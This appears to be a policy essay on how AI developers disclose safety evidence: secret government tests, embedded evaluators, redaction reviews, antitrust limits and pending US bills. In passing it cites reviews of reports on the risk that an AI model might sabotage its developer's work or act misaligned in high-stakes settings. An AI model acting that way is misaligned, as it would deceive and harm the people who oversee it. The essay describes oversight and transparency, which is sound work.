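| Government testing by agreement | Officials examine a model before its release | The company's secrets and the government's own knowledge of weapons |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company and publish their findings | Raw internal data |
| Sharing among developers | Rivals learn about each other; the public learns nothing | Anything that attackers could use |

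### Secret questions and government tests

Leitner and Williams's argument for hiding a test from the bank that takes it depends on the examiner being able to keep the test secret. This is harder with AI because an examiner usually sends the questions to a model on the developer's computers, where the developer can record them. To keep the test secret, the examiner has to write new questions each time or persuade the developer to hand over the model.

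When a test is secret, the public also sees only the result and cannot judge how reliable it is. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the trigger point is 50 correct answers. A model that could answer 55% of all such questions is above the trigger point, but it will score below 50 about 13% of the time by chance. With 400 questions and a trigger point of 200, that happens only about 2% of the time. The examiner can publish the number of questions and the margin of error without revealing any questions.

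Governments can test for some dangers better than companies can because they hold classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment and to do joint research. It is also the industry's main point of contact in the government, so it has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

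Voluntary testing fails when a company refuses it. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute. On 3 December, the British government said in a written answer (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026) that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". Both statements can be true, since the government didn't claim that the institute tests every model. The institute could clear this up, without revealing anything dangerous, by listing the models it has tested and those it requested but didn't receive.

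### Who checks the redactions

A company that redacts its own safety report has a reason to remove whatever embarrasses it. One remedy is to let an outsider read the full version. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed both Anthropic's argument and its redactions, and published two versions of the review with an appendix explaining the differences between them.

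A reviewer who checks only a report's redactions can miss evidence that was left out without being marked. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers another Anthropic report from February 2026, which had no specific redactions. But that report relied heavily on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and gave readers only summaries of the results. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

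The terms of METR's reviews have varied a lot. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, its researcher Lucas Sato said the redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of them affected METR's conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under a contract that let Anthropic cut any passage or veto the whole review, but Anthropic cut nothing. Two weeks later METR published its study of AI-accelerated research under better terms, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from it.

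The likely explanation is that METR had seen much more. The October reviewers had read only an internal version of the Risk Report, while the November team had weeks of access to company data. Deeper access gives evaluators stronger evidence for their conclusions, but more of that evidence is secret.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei models embedded evaluators on the banking industry, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, but it can redact confidential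 information, including evidence that supports their conclusions.

An important difference from banking is that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas METR works inside Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its November study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. But an evaluator that needs access to a company will always have some reason to avoid losing that access.

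Companies also interpret "employee-like" differently. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. Apollo Research, one of the four, had already warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding could achieve little if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if their findings did not influence the company's decisions.

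Evaluators disagree about what they should do once a developer gives them access. Apollo Research wants them to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims and report the results publicly. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims are too vague to verify. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. The better approach probably depends on the threshold. If a developer has set a numerical threshold, an evaluator can rerun the test and report whether the developer's figure is right. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons has no number, so an evaluator has to form a judgement, and readers need to see the evidence behind it.

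Each additional organisation that holds a secret is another place to steal it from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and in May tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. If five organisations hold the same secret and each has a 2% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%.

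### What readers could check in METR's November report

METR's study of Anthropic is the best test so far of disclosure to evaluators only. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes METR's longer list, which also includes forecasts for a future model.

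Anthropic said it made redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". But METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended heavily on them. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

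| METR's finding | What readers could check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The reasoning, but they had to trust the scores of unreleased models |
| The figure is 1.4 when the models of all developers are included | Much of it, using public benchmark scores |
| AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration | Very little |
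| Nothing METR saw would stop progress from accelerating further | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks |

The scores of unreleased models ruled out the argument that Anthropic's progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. As Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at released models could make that argument.

Readers could also see how much the headline figure depended on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative methods. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. An outside researcher could investigate either explanation without seeing anything confidential.

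Benchmark scores show how quickly models improve but not why, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement of how much AI contributed, which METR called substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help progress would have been 1.2 times as fast as before.

The full report might not have settled the question. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. This weakens the claim that the public missed a decisive fact, but it also strengthens the case for showing the evidence to more people, because other experts might have interpreted it differently.

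Some of the secrecy may not have been needed for long. A month after the report, Anthropic published its loss curve and the capability score of an internal model, once OpenAI had released comparable data. Redactions made for competitive reasons could have an expiry date, after which the company would have to publish the material or explain why it still can't.

### What the public is owed

The House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for METR's full report on 27 November. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf a week later, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White repeated that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day in a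 letter of the same title, accepting the case against publication but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the stronger argument here. A committee of MPs can't train a frontier model, so the report could help competitors only if somebody leaked it. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting members read the document in a secure room. Mowshowitz has endorsed a proposal for the US Congress to go further and subpoena the company.

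The reasons for secrecy apply to different readers and last for different lengths of time. A recipe for a pathogen is dangerous in almost anyone's hands and will remain so for years. The details of how a company guards its models are useful mainly to thieves, and only until the company changes its defences. Training methods and compute figures help only the few organisations able to use them, and they go out of date quickly. Anthropic gives both malicious use and commercial sensitivity as reasons for withholding information. Commercial sensitivity covers facts that would speed up a dangerous race as well as facts that would only cost Anthropic money, and the public can't tell which kind Anthropic is withholding. An evaluator who has seen the material could label each redaction with its reason.

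One argument against limiting disclosure to these groups is accountability. People exposed to a risk they didn't choose should at least know how much of it somebody has decided they may bear, and who decided. Byrne makes a similar argument, writing that the committee needs evidence to judge the risks to "our country and constituents". Cotra adds that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but stand to gain much less than company employees from going faster, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.

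US rules limit the radiation dose that a nuclear plant's operations may give a member of the public to one millisievert a year. The limit and the agency that set it are public, but the plans for guarding the plant are secret. By analogy, the public should have a description of each AI threshold, the promised response and the names of those who chose them, but has no claim to the questions used to test whether a model can help make weapons.

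Nuclear operators also have to report publicly how much radioactive material they release each year. This is a weaker precedent for having AI developers publish how close they are to a threshold, because that information may lead rivals to speed up, while a plant's figures give other plants no reason to release more. A confidential report to a regulator answers part of the accountability argument, as long as the public knows the report exists and can replace the politicians who oversee the regulator.

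### Rivals and antitrust law

Sharing only among developers does the least for accountability, and it informs the people most likely to race in response. It is also hard to arrange. Cotra writes that companies have tried to share safety evidence privately and found it very hard, for both social and legal reasons, and that competitors mostly learn about each other's safety work from what they publish.

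The legal problem is antitrust. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and developers that agree to delay their models are agreeing to supply less, as a cartel would. A good motive may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding was needed because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Developers would be making a similar argument if they defended a common limit on the grounds that competition makes AI dangerous.

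The antitrust risk depends on what developers share. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyberattacks without antitrust trouble, as long as they didn't also exchange prices or business plans. Warning a rival about a new way around its safety filters looks much like sharing technical information, while telling it when the next training run will start, or how capable the resulting model should be, looks more like sharing business plans. Developers would need this second kind of information to hold each other to a limit, which is one reason Amodei expects some coordination to need government support.

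An intermediary can test several companies' models without any company having to show its data to a competitor. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version. Each company could therefore keep out evidence that made it look bad.

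When there are few companies, publishing only their average score can still reveal a lot about individual scores. If three developers score 70, 80 and 90 and the intermediary announces an average of 80, the developer with 90 can work out that the other two scores total 150. Announcing only that none of them has reached the trigger point would reveal much less.

### The bills before Congress

Congress could settle some of these questions by law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees without reaching the floor, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals under consideration in early December. The last row of the table is an inference from who would do the testing.

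| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| **Condition for release** | Model meets government safety standards | Government approval | No binding federal standards, but the government can block dangerous models |
| **Who would first hold the confidential evidence** | Officials | Private verifiers, then the licensing authority | Private verifiers |

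If officials did the testing, Congress could more easily question the people who had seen the evidence, but the evidence would not automatically become public, because US freedom of information law exempts trade secrets. Congress could not question private verifiers as easily, so the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would depend more on what verifiers must publish about their methods, findings and redactions.

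The MONITOR Act's licences would also tell the public that a released model had passed, without anyone needing to see its score, much like the pass/fail announcements that Inostroza and Pavan recommend. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. If CAISI published each company's limit, rivals could use it to estimate when that company's next model would arrive, whereas a common limit for the whole industry would reveal less.

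Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make dangerous models harder to block. A regulator that can't easily stop a model's release also has less leverage to demand confidential evidence about the model. In his November essay, Amodei argued for legislation that includes auditing and embedded evaluators.

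Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so mid-2028 at the earliest. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and outsiders will struggle to notice unless the auditors publish their methods and list what they had to leave out.
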